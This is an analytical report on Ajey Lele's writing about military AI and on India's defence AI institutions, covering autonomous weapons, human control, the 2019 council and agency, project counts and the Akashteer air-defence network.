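# Ajey Lele on India's Defence AI Policy and Institutions

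## Who is Ajey Lele, and which institutions run India's defence AI?

Ajey Lele is an Indian defence analyst and retired air force officer who writes about space, weapons of mass destruction and new military technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). He is Deputy Director General of the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA), a New Delhi think tank that India's Ministry of Defence funds. Lele wants India to invest heavily in military AI. Two bodies inside the ministry steer India's military AI work: the Defence AI Council, which the defence minister chairs, and the Defence AI Project Agency, which sets standards for AI projects and funds them. The ministry created both in February 2019, on the advice of a task force it had set up a year earlier.

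### Career and position

Lele began his career in the Indian Air Force and retired early, as a group captain, to pursue academic work. MP-IDSA's profile page, *Ajey Lele*, lists a master's degree in physics from Pune University, a master's and an MPhil in defence and strategic studies from Madras University, and a doctorate from the School of International Studies at Jawaharlal Nehru University. He has written ten books and edited eight, and in 2013 he won the K. Subrahmanyam Award for work in strategic and security studies. His training is in physics and strategy rather than computer science, and AI is one of many technologies he follows.

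Lele has held several positions at the institute while writing about AI. In 2019 he was a senior fellow and headed its Centre on Strategic Technologies. A March 2023 notice lists him as a consultant. By October 2025 he was Deputy Director General, a senior post in an organisation that depends on defence ministry funding.

That matters because the ministry also runs the programmes he writes about. MP-IDSA attaches a disclaimer to its notices of his articles, saying that the views are personal and reflect neither the institute's position nor the government's. The disclaimer doesn't show how freely someone in his post would criticise the ministry. There is some evidence that he does criticise Indian policy. In March 2026 he published an article on NavIC, India's satellite navigation system, with the words "India's misplaced space priorities" in its title, and he called the story an eye-opener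 for the country's planners. But NavIC is a project of the civilian space agency, so the article is weak evidence of how he would treat the defence ministry. His 2025 article on military AI opens with a speech by the defence minister and ends by endorsing the speech's main demand, more investment in home-grown technology, though he may simply agree with the minister.

### His writings on military AI

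The earliest of the main texts is Lele's (2019) book *Disruptive Technologies for the Militaries and Security*, which surveys technologies that could upset existing ways of fighting. Springer released the e-book on 28 December 2018 and the hardcover on 14 January 2019. The seventh chapter covers AI, and others cover genomics, big data, hypersonic weapons, blockchain and 3D printing. Overall, Lele argues that technology alone can't win a war, though technological superiority gives an advantage and can deter an enemy. Lele adds that armed forces may have to change their doctrine before they benefit much from new technology.

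At almost the same time, Lele (2019) published *Debating Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* in the institute's *Journal of Defence Studies*. The article, his longest on the subject, defines and classifies weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention, and reviews the legal and moral dispute over them.

*Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is MP-IDSA's notice of a piece Lele wrote for the March 2023 issue of the magazine *Defence & Security Alert*. Its boldest claim is that AI might emerge as a "new nuclear power" and rearrange the global order. *Algorithmic Warfare* (Lele, 2025) is a commentary he wrote two and a half years later for the Society for the Study of Peace and Conflict. The title is an academic term for the use of algorithms, chiefly AI, in military systems and tactics. The commentary is his most direct statement of what India should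 do.

In early 2026 he wrote often for general readers. Three February articles were about the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting that India hosted in New Delhi. In one, he predicted that progress on AI norms would be slow and voluntary, with consensus taking the place of binding rules. A fourth article was about data centres in orbit. On 6 March he wrote in *The Wire*, an Indian news site, about American and Israeli use of AI in the war on Iran. He credited Anthropic with insisting on lawful use of its tools, but described companies such as OpenAI as ready to meet the US military's demands.

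Lele also sat on a panel about defence AI at the summit. Samvada World's write-up, *AI as India's Next Force Multiplier* (2026), reports the panel's opinions, including that good data management comes first and that humans must oversee critical decisions. It credits these opinions to the panel as a whole, so none can safely be attributed to Lele himself.

### The task force of 2018

India's defence AI institutions date back to an order of 2 February 2018, when the Ministry of Defence set up a task force on AI under N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of Tata Sons, the Tata group's holding company. (The ministry later told parliament the date was in March, but its own paperwork suggests it was February.) In the order, the ministry reasoned that AI is a dual-use technology, able to drive economic growth and also to "provide military superiority", and that India has a large pool of engineers.

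The magazine FORCE counted 18 members. They included Gulshan Rai, the National Cyber Security Coordinator; officers of the army, navy and air force; and the head of Bharat Electronics Limited (BEL), a state-owned electronics firm. The space agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, universities and think tanks also had seats. R. Shashank Reddy of Carnegie India, one of the think-tank members, complained in a piece for the Carnegie Endowment (2018) that a different report on AI in India had treated national security in a "perfunctory manner". He wanted to read more about how to get the military and private companies to work closely together.

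In March 2018, India's Ministry of Defence told parliament in a written reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), that the task force would examine how to apply AI to national security, study what leading countries and other Indian agencies were doing, identify priorities and make recommendations. Its aims had grown by May, when Nirmala Sitharaman, then defence minister, opened a workshop on the 21st to list possible uses of AI. Eight goals followed, which the trade news site FIINews published in *Minister sets goals for Task Force* (2018). Some were plainly military: a "tactical deterrent in the region", autonomous robots, stronger cyber defence and a picture of the "transformative weaponry" of the future. The others were to support peaceful and commercial uses, keep non-state actors in check, improve data collection and analysis, and "mitigate catastrophic risk".

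According to *Defence sector to use AI/ML* (2018), which relays a ministry press release, the task force held a one-day workshop where it heard from the three services and the coast guard, nine state-owned defence companies, and the Ordnance Factory Board, which then ran the government's arms factories. These organisations would use or build the systems, so the consultation drew heavily on insiders, although the task force had noticed that most AI work in India was happening in private companies.

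Chandrasekaran's task force submitted its final report to Sitharaman on 30 June 2018, less than five months after the founding order, according to NDTV's *Report On AI Use For Military Superiority Submitted To Defence Minister* (2018). Ajay Bhatt, a junior defence minister, gave the clearest list of its main recommendations in a March 2022 reply to parliament, which Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects* reprints. The task force wanted AI written into defence strategy, a high-level council and a project agency to advance it, and a dedicated budget. It asked for a data management office with an officer in charge, bigger data centres and a shared network of test beds. It also recommended AI courses in every defence training centre and a framework for working with industry and start-ups, including rules on who would own the resulting intellectual property.

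### The 2019 order

On 8 February 2019, India's Ministry of Defence created the council and the agency in a four-page order, *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force* (2019). In the same order, the ministry set aside money for five years and told every organisation under it to build AI into its strategy. It also told training centres to offer AI courses and encouraged officers to take internships and sabbaticals at AI companies.

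The order omits parts of the task force's plan. It does not create a data management office or a network of test beds, although the agency could spend its funds on preparing data and on infrastructure. By March 2022, each service had filled part of this gap with its own data policy and data management officers. The order also does not mention catastrophic risk, one of the eight goals of May 2018.

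**The Defence AI Council**, chaired by the defence minister, is India's top defence AI body. Its members are the chiefs of the three services, the Defence Secretary, the Secretary for Defence Production, the head of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO, the government's military research body), the ministry's financial adviser, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the chief of the Integrated Defence Staff (the headquarters for joint work among the services). The ministry can add eminent people from industry and universities. The council must meet twice a year, and more often if needed.

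The council gives strategic guidance, deals with disputes about sharing data, guides partnerships with industry, and reviews recommendations to acquire technology or start-ups. It can adjust the funding. It also reviews whether the forces are using AI ethically, safely and securely, and protecting privacy.

**The Defence AI Project Agency** handles the details. Its chairman is the Secretary for Defence Production, the civil servant who heads the department for India's defence industry. The service headquarters, the Integrated Defence Staff, DRDO and the state-owned firms all send representatives, and the ministry can add outsiders here too. ELP's *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Indian Defence Services* (2019), a law firm's summary written five days after the order, lists the agency's main powers as setting standards and operating procedures for AI projects, making policy on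 intellectual property, and providing for the selection of industrial partners. The agency also chooses a preferred set of software tools and platforms, reviews project priorities, and checks that projects are delivered on time and on budget.

The Secretary for Defence Production chairs the agency and is also member secretary of the council, the person who would normally prepare its business. The Secretary's department also oversees the state-owned firms whose projects the agency reviews. This should make coordination easy, but it leaves the agency little independence from those firms. Ethics and safety appear only among the duties of the council, a group of very senior people who are required to meet only twice a year. The agency follows projects more closely, but its duties cover quality, cost, timing and standards.

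### DRDO, the services and the state-owned firms

These organisations kept their own AI work instead of handing it over to the new bodies. In March 2018, before the task force had reported, the ministry named existing research projects on image and video processing, teams of robots, and software to manage and summarise intelligence reports. DRDO does this kind of research in its own laboratories. Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022) names three dedicated to AI and related fields: the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Bengaluru and two "young scientist" laboratories, one for AI and one for cognitive technologies. DRDO's other system laboratories have started AI groups, which aim to add AI features to all their products.

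The army, navy and air force are the customers for defence AI, and they develop some of it themselves. They have an AI subcommittee and a joint working group, and each service has chosen the areas in which it wants AI projects. The air force has a unit that writes applications, including one for planning and analysing campaigns. The state-owned firms, which make most of India's military equipment, each work from an AI roadmap. By 2022 they had finished some of the listed projects. Start-ups take part mainly through Innovations for Defence Excellence (iDEX), the ministry's funding scheme for small firms.

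### One project, from request to delivery

Suppose the navy wants software that monitors coastal radar and camera feeds and flags boats that behave oddly. The 2019 order lists duties but doesn't set out a procedure, so the steps that follow are a rough reconstruction of how the project would probably proceed.

Naval headquarters defines the need and decides whether to pay from its own AI allotment or seek the agency's money. The agency reviews how the project ranks against others and must also classify the software as a component, a subsystem or a whole system. If the agency is paying, it releases the money in stages as the project reaches agreed milestones.

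For data, the navy has its own recordings, but the coast guard may have better ones. If the two can't agree on sharing data, the matter can go to the council, because data sharing is one of its duties and isn't listed among the agency's.

A DRDO laboratory, BEL or a start-up might build the software. If the builder is a private firm, the agency's policies govern how the navy chooses it and who owns the code. The builder follows the agency's standards and, where possible, uses its preferred tools. The agency checks progress against the schedule and budget. Once a first version works, the agency reviews the plan for wider deployment with the sailors and officers who will use the software, and the navy trains them. The council may ask whether the system is safe and its use ethical, but the order sets no point at which it must do so.

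The order doesn't explicitly give the agency the power to cancel a failing project. It also doesn't mention the ministry's ordinary procurement rules, which a large purchase would presumably have to satisfy too. It lists the ministry's quality assurance directorates only among the organisations that must adopt AI, and doesn't make them responsible for testing other organisations' AI.

The basic structure was still in place in 2026. Gowri (2026), in a paper on the governance of defence AI, treats the council and the agency as India's institutional foundation and argues that the country now also needs comprehensive regulatory mechanisms. A newer arrangement began in October 2026, when the Integrated Defence Staff signed a memorandum with Sarvam, an Indian AI company, for projects across all three services. The pact runs for five years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact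 With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026). The services will share the same underlying models and can use lessons from one service's project in the next, according to Prokerala's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026). The Integrated Defence Staff will facilitate the work. The 2019 order gave it seats on the council and the agency but no such task.

### Lele on these bodies

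Lele has published little about these bodies, and his 2019 article names no Indian defence AI body. It probably omits the council and the agency because of timing, since he was still consulting sources in late December 2018 and the ministry created both in February 2019. The task force had already reported in mid-2018, but the article is not about Indian administration, and its examples are mostly American, Israeli and Russian weapons.

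The 2025 article is harder to explain that way. Lele begins with the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, addressing iDEX start-ups in New Delhi and closes by urging India to keep investing and build its own capabilities. The defence minister chairs the council, but Lele does not mention this or name the agency, the task force or DRDO.

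## What does Lele want military AI to do, and how much should machines decide?

Lele wants armed forces to use AI widely. He accepts that some weapons must fire without waiting for a person, but he wants commanders to keep control of them. His fullest explanation of how autonomous fire and command control can be combined is in his 2019 article on lethal autonomous weapon systems.

Lele writes that militaries develop AI mainly to improve equipment they already have and to build new kinds of weapons. His example of LANTIRN fits the first purpose. This pair of pods helped American fighter pilots fly low at night and find targets in the 1991 Gulf War, and a later upgrade detects targets automatically. Perdix, a Pentagon project to build a swarm of 20 or more small drones, fits the second. The drones decide collectively how to reach a goal and regroup if some drop out.

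Lele sees practical advantages in removing the crew. A machine that doesn't have to keep anyone alive can be smaller and stealthier, stay out longer, and enter areas with nuclear or chemical contamination. It could cost a third as much as a crewed platform to buy and two-thirds as much to run, though he seems to take these figures from a 2005 American naval paper.

### Levels of autonomy

Lele sorts military systems into three levels. At the lowest, tele-operation, a person controls the machine remotely, as with the American Predator and Reaper drones. An automated system follows its programming without waiting for commands. His example is the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone whose onboard computers fly it while people mostly monitor. A fully autonomous system decides for itself how to operate, and can learn and adapt. Here his example is the Aegis Combat System, which the US Navy has used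 since the 1970s and which can carry out every step from detecting a threat to destroying it.

The scale mixes up who flies a system with who decides to fire. The Predator and the Global Hawk differ in who flies them, while Aegis is at the top because it can fire on its own. Aegis doesn't fit the top level well, since Lele elsewhere calls it a "dumb" system and describes nothing in it that learns. Whether a machine can kill without human approval doesn't depend on how new or sophisticated it is.

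Lele's other way of sorting systems, by what the human does, is more useful. A human in the loop takes an active part in the decision, a human on the loop can step in and stop a machine that otherwise proceeds by itself, and a human out of the loop only watches. In 2019 Lele thought most autonomous weapons still had a human in the loop, but that the trend was towards having one on the loop. He described "out of the loop" as a contested concept and didn't endorse it.

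### The argument from missile defence

Lele's main argument for full autonomy concerns missile defence. He writes that more than 30 countries have ballistic missiles and that an incoming missile leaves very little time for anyone to intervene. The defence has to decide in a split second, which he thinks only a fully autonomous system can do.

He describes how this works in THAAD, an American system that destroys ballistic missiles as they descend. An infrared satellite detects the heat of a launch and warns the ground. Once the system confirms the threat, a long-range radar follows the missile, and computers calculate its path from the tracking data. The system then chooses the most effective battery of interceptors and fires. Lele says the whole process is autonomous.

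The argument is strongest at very short range. A warship's last defence is a radar-guided gun, which Lele says covers a radius of two miles (about 3.2 kilometres). A cruise missile flying at 300 metres a second, just below the speed of sound, crosses that distance in about 11 seconds. At three times the speed of sound, it takes just over three seconds. No sailor could check the radar track and approve each burst of fire in that time.

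THAAD is a weaker example, because a ballistic missile with a range of several hundred kilometres is in the air for minutes. Computers have to do the tracking and aiming, but an officer may have time to cancel the shot. So Lele shows that missile defence needs fast machines, but not that all of it has to keep humans out of the loop.

The argument is harder to extend to weapons that choose whom to attack. An incoming missile must be intercepted before it hits, and its speed and path make it fairly easy to recognise. But when a drone searches a town for enemy fighters, the attacker can usually wait, and a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman or a farmer. Lele himself raises this difficulty when he asks how a machine can be responsible for decisions if "a battle tank and an old lady on a wheelchair" are both just bits and bytes to it. He adds that after a wrongful killing it may be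 unclear whom to blame, because the fault could lie in the program or in the machine's own deliberations.

A better argument for autonomy in attack is that jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, leaving the drone to act alone or fail. But this argument doesn't depend on reaction time, and it doesn't require letting the drone choose its targets freely. A commander could restrict the drone to warships in a particular stretch of sea, for example.

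Lele offers the reassurance that autonomy is never absolute. Existing systems act alone only after launch, on a limited task that people have programmed, and he expects some human involvement always to remain, if only "at a distant level". That is true, but people can be involved without deciding whom a weapon kills, as when they lay landmines, which he lists as the first automatically triggered lethal weapon. He also concedes that "there is no looking back" once an autonomous system has decided to fire.

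He therefore says militaries must keep these weapons under effective control and fit them into their war-fighting doctrines "with due diligence". He doesn't explain what due diligence would involve, such as who approves a weapon or what tests it must pass. He is clearer about international rules, saying that states should develop norms for research and use. He is also open to a treaty that would regulate autonomous weapons "or even prohibit them if needed".

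### Are autonomous weapons mainly defensive?

In 2019 Lele also argued that fully autonomous weapons are mainly defensive. He wrote that almost all those in service defended against missiles, and that no machine can decide why, when or where to start a conflict unless someone programs it to.

That reasoning confuses starting a war with attacking during one. A drone that hunts tanks in the third month of a war is an offensive weapon even though it didn't start the war. Lele's article includes a counterexample, the Tomahawk cruise missile, which exists to attack and which he counts among the important autonomous systems of the 1990s. He also expected drone swarms to become more effective and usable than missile defences within a few years, so he knew the balance might change.

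Attack drones with autonomous functions have become important enough in recent wars that "mainly defensive" is no longer a safe description. *The First AI War* (Pradhan, 2026), a commentary from Lele's institute, describes the LUCAS drone, which the United States has used against Iran. It crashes into its target and costs about $35,000, compared with more than $2.4 million for a Tomahawk. American engineers copied it from an Iranian drone, the Shahed-136, and its AI lets it manoeuvre autonomously and in swarms, though Pradhan doesn't show that it chooses its own targets. Lele didn't repeat the "mainly defensive" claim in 2025, when he wrote that drones and loitering munitions (which circle an area until they find something to strike) could work with little or no human intervention.

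Defensive systems can make terrible mistakes too. Pradhan cites an incident on 1 March 2026, when Kuwait, on alert for Iranian missiles and drones, mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. But a crewed Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired the shots, so the incident is better evidence that people get confused in a crowded sky than that autonomous systems fail.

### From weapons to networks

By October 2025 Lele was writing less about individual weapons and more about the networks that connect them. He argues that algorithmic warfare strengthens network-centric warfare, an older idea in which information networks join sensors, weapons and decision-makers so a force can act faster. AI combines data from satellites, drones, ground sensors and computer networks, gives the commander a clearer picture and recommends what to do. Lele traces the approach back to the computers of the Second World War and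 the automated air defences of the 1960s, so he sees it as an extension of existing practice.

Lele names three risks in one sentence. The first is algorithmic bias, meaning systematic errors a system may pick up from its data. The second is manipulation by an adversary, who might feed the system misleading inputs. The third is unintended escalation, where automated reactions make a conflict worse than either side wanted. He doesn't say how India should guard against any of them.

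Lele reports both sides of the debate over human control but doesn't choose between them. Many people argue that a human must authorise lethal action because machines lack judgement, a sense of context and accountability. Others think full autonomy is inevitable because modern war demands speed and endurance, and communications may fail. Some of them add that algorithms may be more objective than people and make fewer errors. Lele presents the choice as between a human in the loop and full autonomy, and leaves out the human on the loop, which he had called the trend in 2019. That is a pity, since human-on-the-loop control is the obvious compromise for many of the cases he cares about.

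### Anthropic and the Iran war

Lele was more worried in March 2026, when he wrote in The Wire about the American and Israeli war on Iran. US Central Command was reportedly using Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battle plans. Anthropic had refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous targeting and mass domestic surveillance. It argued that current AI was not reliable enough for autonomous targeting and that mass domestic surveillance would violate fundamental rights. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic stood to lose contracts worth $200 million.

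Lele found it "heartening" that a private company would take a stand for the ethical use of technology. He accused the United States and Israel of adding AI to their defence systems "without due diligence", which he had set as the standard in 2019. He also declared that the era of Just War, the tradition that sets moral conditions for going to war and for fighting it, was over. He ended by asking militaries not to rely too much on untested systems and calling for watchful oversight, rigorous testing and ethical safeguards.

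Some of the details don't support him as well as he thinks. He sees a "clear contradiction" between Trump's order and the continued use of Claude, but the order gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, as both he and Fortune (2026) report. He contrasts Anthropic with OpenAI, but notes that OpenAI claimed the same two safeguards. He admits he can't explain this and guesses that there is some unknown arrangement.

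His praise for Anthropic is also open to dispute. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the company was comfortable with its models supporting a campaign that hit over 1,700 targets in 72 hours, and calls its position "risk management dressed as moral philosophy". Gizmodo's *The Pentagon’s Claude Use in Iran Is a Reminder* makes the narrower criticism that Anthropic objected to hypothetical future uses, not to anything the military was then doing. Lele's description of Claude's work, which includes identifying targets, partly supports these critics. Still, he mostly admired Anthropic for refusing a powerful customer, which it did even though doing so hurt the company.

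The Iran war also shows a problem that Lele's categories don't capture well. Claude isn't a weapon, and people still approved the strikes, so formally there was a human in the loop. But Pradhan reports almost 900 American strikes in the first 12 hours, an average of one every 48 seconds. The attacker chose this pace, unlike in missile defence, where the enemy forces people to hurry. Staff can prepare strikes in advance and work on many at once, so they may have had more than 48 seconds per target, but Pradhan still concludes that operators had little chance to check what the software gave them. The commentary cites the strike on a girls' school in Minab as an example, where old intelligence probably kept AI systems from recognising the school as separate from a nearby military site. How far AI was to blame for that strike is still disputed.

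Lele's article is consistent with the February summit panel's collective view, as Samvada World reported it, that humans must oversee critical decisions. But his advice is for militaries in general, and he doesn't apply it to India's.

### India's official position

India's main safeguard is the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence framework, which Chief of Defence Staff General Anil Chauhan and the head of DRDO launched on 17 October 2024. DRDO (2024) lists five principles that developers and evaluators should use to judge a system: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The framework is risk-based and sets criteria for each principle, and accompanying guidelines give specific measures for meeting them during development. At the launch, Chauhan said that AI systems must work as intended and withstand attacks by adversaries.

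The framework covers two of the risks that Lele named a year later, bias and manipulation, but none of its five principles deals directly with escalation or requires human control. NATO's principles for military AI, by comparison, include lawfulness, accountability and governability. An Indian commander with an accurate, secure and well-documented targeting program still could not tell from the five principles whether a person must approve each strike.

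India's diplomats do address human control. In Geneva in June 2026, Ambassador Charanjeet Singh said that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reported. India's foreign secretary had said in February that decisions on nuclear weapons would stay under human control, according to News On AIR (2026). On 21 October, Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of parliament speaking for India at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, presented the 2024 framework as India's domestic safeguard. She named reliability, safety and transparency among its principles, according to Prokerala's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation*. A framework for evaluating software is useful, but it doesn't by itself fulfil the promise of human responsibility.

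India is more cautious about international rules than Lele was in 2019. MP-IDSA's *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, an issue brief on autonomous weapons, explains the government's reasoning. India holds that humanitarian law applies to a weapon's effects, whatever technology it uses. Existing rules, for instance, ban blinding lasers but not lasers in general. India also holds that humans must answer for what a weapon does, and that autonomous weapons might be more precise and so spare civilians. It considers a binding treaty premature while the technology is young and states can't agree on what autonomy means, and thinks one could put India at a disadvantage against China and Pakistan. India therefore prefers a voluntary political declaration.

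India hasn't opposed every step towards rules. In November 2025 it voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, after the sponsors accommodated some of its concerns. Indian diplomats said in the Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India's Explanation of Vote* (2025) that the right forum was still the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members have discussed the subject since 2013 and whose expert group works by consensus. States meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to open a path towards an international agreement. Most wanted it to be legally binding, while the United States and Russia were reluctant, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). In 2019 Lele was open to a prohibition, which puts him closer to that majority than to his government, although by February 2026 he expected only voluntary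 norms.

### Is there an Indian doctrine?

India doesn't appear to have a public doctrine on military AI. Gowri's (2025) survey, *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, lists the council and the agency, the 2024 framework, procurement rules that cover AI projects, and a 15-year technology roadmap. None of these gives commanders a doctrine on when a machine may select or attack a target, though the services could have unpublished guidance.

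Gowri also finds that India's arrangements depend on each organisation's internal practices, without enforceable rules or penalties. The paper predicts that militaries will start with a human in the loop, move to a human on the loop as systems improve, and perhaps eventually remove the human. That would make human control temporary, whereas India's diplomats describe it as a principle. MP-IDSA's brief recommends that defence planners build human-in-the-loop controls into any Indian autonomous weapon prototype. A published doctrine could make that a requirement and specify which defensive systems, such as a ship's last-ditch gun, are exempt.

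## What have the agency, DRDO and the state-owned firms delivered?

India's state-owned defence firms had developed 77 AI products by 31 March 2025, from a list of 146 projects. DRDO has produced face recognition and translation systems and is researching much more. The government credits Akashteer, an army air-defence network made by the state-owned electronics firm BEL, with stopping Pakistani drones and missiles in May 2025, but it isn't clear that Akashteer uses AI. The ministry says far less about whether troops use the 77 products, or what the council and the agency contributed to any of this work.

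### The project counts

The junior minister Ajay Bhatt told parliament in March 2022 that the firms had finished 26 of the 61 projects on their AI roadmaps, as Indian Defence Industries reported. That August, the Press Information Bureau published a second reply in which Bhatt raised the figures to 40 of 70. The Ministry of Defence's *Annual Report 2023-24* and *Annual Report 2024-25* give later totals.

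| Date | Projects listed | Finished | Left over | Share finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2022 | 61 | 26 | 35 | 43% |
| 1 August 2022 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| 31 December 2023 | 117 | 60 | 57 | 51% |
| 31 March 2025 | 146 | 77 | 69 | 53% |

The firms finished 14 projects in the four months between Bhatt's two replies, then only 37 in the next 32 months. The early rush coincided with the ministry's first defence AI exhibition, on 11 July 2022, and the firms may have hurried to finish projects in time for it. Since then the ministry has added projects faster than the firms have finished them, so the backlog has roughly doubled. The longer list could reflect more demand from the forces, so it isn't necessarily a bad sign.

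The table's rows count slightly different things. In 2022 the ministry counted completed projects, but its annual reports count developed products, and one project might yield two products or none. The ministry also described the full list as projects "identified" in 2023, but as projects "undertaken" in 2025. An identified project may be only an idea, while an undertaken one has presumably started. The table is good enough to show growth, but not for precise comparisons between years.

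Another figure often appears beside these: 75, the number of AI products that the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, launched at the July 2022 exhibition. Asif, a research intern at the Indian think tank IMPRI, writes that they came from the services, DRDO, private companies and start-ups as well as the state-owned firms. So the 75 can't be added to the firms' totals, and its closeness to the later figure of 77 is a coincidence.

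None of the counts shows that soldiers use the products. The ministry doesn't say which units received them, how many it bought or how well they performed. The Statesman names three that state-owned firms showed in 2022: BEL's software for transcribing and analysing speech, a monitor from the vehicle maker BEML that detects tired drivers, and a program from the shipbuilder GRSE that finds faulty welds in X-ray images. The weld checker sounds useful, but it is for shipyard inspectors, so a firm can complete a project like that without the armed forces adopting anything.

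Procurement orders would be a better measure. The start-up scheme iDEX (2026) lists products that buyers have ordered, including an AI-enabled system against hostile drones. A similar list for the state-owned firms would answer much of the question. The closest thing to a usage figure is from 2022, when OpenGov Asia reported that the army's new AI centre in Madhya Pradesh oversaw more than 140 deployments. It described them only as "emerging tech", so some may not involve AI.

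### What DRDO builds

DRDO's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics works mainly on intelligence. DRDO's *AI/ML Technology*, a list of development tasks, assigns it video and satellite data analysis, machine translation, and object detection with few training examples. The young scientist laboratory for AI works on language models and voice cloning, and is learning to detect and make deepfakes. The young scientist laboratory for cognitive technology has no task on the list.

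The AI groups in DRDO's other laboratories do more varied work. In 2025 the ministry and DRDO answered questions from Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, which printed the replies in *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). One laboratory forecasts avalanches in the Himalayas. Another uses machine learning to design alloys that stay strong at high temperatures, which has cut the number of experiments it needs. RCI, a missile laboratory, has field-tested AI for missiles, though the replies don't describe the tests.

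**Face recognition under disguise** is meant to spot intruders at sensitive sites. Such systems usually use a neural network to turn each picture of a face into a list of numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person, even if he has grown a beard or put on dark glasses. The software compares each face on camera with those on a watchlist and alerts the guards when the match is close enough. Training requires many pictures of disguised people, which are scarce. This is probably one reason the young scientist laboratory works on generating artificial disguises. Accepting looser matches catches more intruders but also stops more innocent people. The ministry gave the committee no error rates.

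**The Mandarin translator** is a portable device that translates spoken Mandarin into Hindi or English without a network connection, so a patrol on the Chinese border could use it where there is no signal. A typical design uses one model to convert speech into text and a second to translate the text. The models have to be small enough to run on the device, which usually makes them less accurate.

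**Sonar classification** is at an earlier stage. DRDO's naval laboratory, NPOL, is researching software that identifies a vessel's type from its noise. Engines and propellers produce characteristic sounds, which a model can learn from labelled recordings. The method is passive, so a submarine can use it without sending out a pulse that would reveal its presence. DRDO is also developing automatic target recognition for torpedoes and underwater mines, which could sink the wrong ship if they misidentify a target.

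When the committee asked which AI applications the forces currently use, the ministry named face recognition and the translation of speech and text. It said tools for analysing data after missions were still in development. The ministry may have left out secret systems, but the list is short given that the task force reported seven years earlier.

The research also extends to lethal autonomous weapons, as ThePrint's *India developing lethal autonomous weapon systems, database of citizens' crime risk* (2026) reported. ThePrint attributes the work to DRDO, but the committee's text attributes it more broadly, to state-owned firms, universities, start-ups and other organisations. The work was not entirely new, since Rajnath Singh's website lists the same category among the products of July 2022. The ministry conceded to the committee that AI techniques "are not amenable for verified decision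 making" and could have unintended results. It preferred "semi-automatic control", with AI making recommendations.

DRDO's general record gives some reason to expect delays. By March 2023, 23 of its 55 high-priority projects had missed their deadlines, and nine of those had also gone over budget, according to Editorji's *High-priority defence projects have missed deadlines* (2023). But these projects were for systems such as missiles, radars and combat vehicles, so the figures don't show whether DRDO's AI work does better or worse.

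### Akashteer and Operation Sindoor

Operation Sindoor was India's campaign of strikes against Pakistan in May 2025. Pakistan responded with drones and missiles, aimed at military targets in at least 15 places on the night of 7–8 May alone, according to the Press Information Bureau.

That October, Lele wrote that the defence minister had "clearly implied" that some new technologies had succeeded in the operation. The minister's speech covered AI, autonomous systems, drones, quantum computing and directed-energy weapons, so the claim would be true even if only drones had succeeded. Lele repeats the claim without naming a system or adding evidence.

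Akashteer is the obvious candidate. Army air defence traditionally relied on separate radars and manual decisions. Akashteer links several types of radar to vehicle-mounted control centres, and its software combines the radar reports into a single live picture of the sky. If three radars detect the same drone, for example, the operators should see one drone, not three. The system distinguishes friendly from hostile aircraft, shares the picture with air force and navy networks, and helps direct the guns and missiles. BEL had delivered 100 control centres by the end of the 2024–25 financial year.

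It is much less clear that any of this is AI. The government's account, the Press Information Bureau's *Akashteer*, calls the system "automated" and says it allows automated decisions to engage targets, but never uses the words "artificial intelligence". ThePrint called it "fully artificial intelligence-driven" the same month, although the BEL statement it quoted made no such claim. Ordinary mathematical methods can combine radar tracks without machine learning, and Lele traces automated air defence to the 1960s. AI could help tell small drones from birds or rank threats, but these accounts don't show that Akashteer uses it for either purpose.

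The ministry's later behaviour also suggests caution. Its officials appeared before the parliamentary committee on 26 June 2025, less than seven weeks after the fighting. The committee asked about AI in surveillance, intelligence and warfare, but the ministry's printed answers on defence don't mention Akashteer or Operation Sindoor. Secrecy is unlikely to explain the omission, because the government had been publicising Akashteer since May. The Ministry of Defence also lists the 100 control centres among BEL's general achievements, not in its passage on AI.

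Akashteer probably helped, whether or not it uses AI. The Week's *Akashteer didn't roar or flash* (2025) reported that this was its first use in live combat. In *Algorithms are the new ammunition. Atmanirbharta now means owning the code*, Ranjan (2026) wrote that "It worked" and that Indian defences "met and blunted" the attacks. Ranjan is a civil servant, and his article gives no sign that he took part in the fighting.

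The government goes much further, saying Akashteer "intercepted and neutralised every inbound projectile" on the night of 9–10 May. Akashteer doesn't intercept anything by itself; guns and missiles do the shooting. In another account, the Press Information Bureau credits Akash missiles, the older Pechora and OSA-AK systems, and the air force's own command network, which it says provided real-time coordination. Outsiders can't test the claim about Akashteer from the government's accounts, which omit how many drones and missiles came in, how many the defences missed and how often they fired at nothing. The accounts also don't credit the council or the agency with any part in Akashteer.

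### The council and the agency

The ministry's annual reports contain little information about how the council and the agency perform. The 2023–24 and 2024–25 reports explain in almost identical words why the ministry created the two bodies, then give the product count. Their passages on AI omit how often the council met, although the 2019 order requires two meetings a year, and what standards the agency has issued. The later report adds one item, an "AI Maturity Model" that organisations can use to assess their own capabilities, but gives no results from its use.

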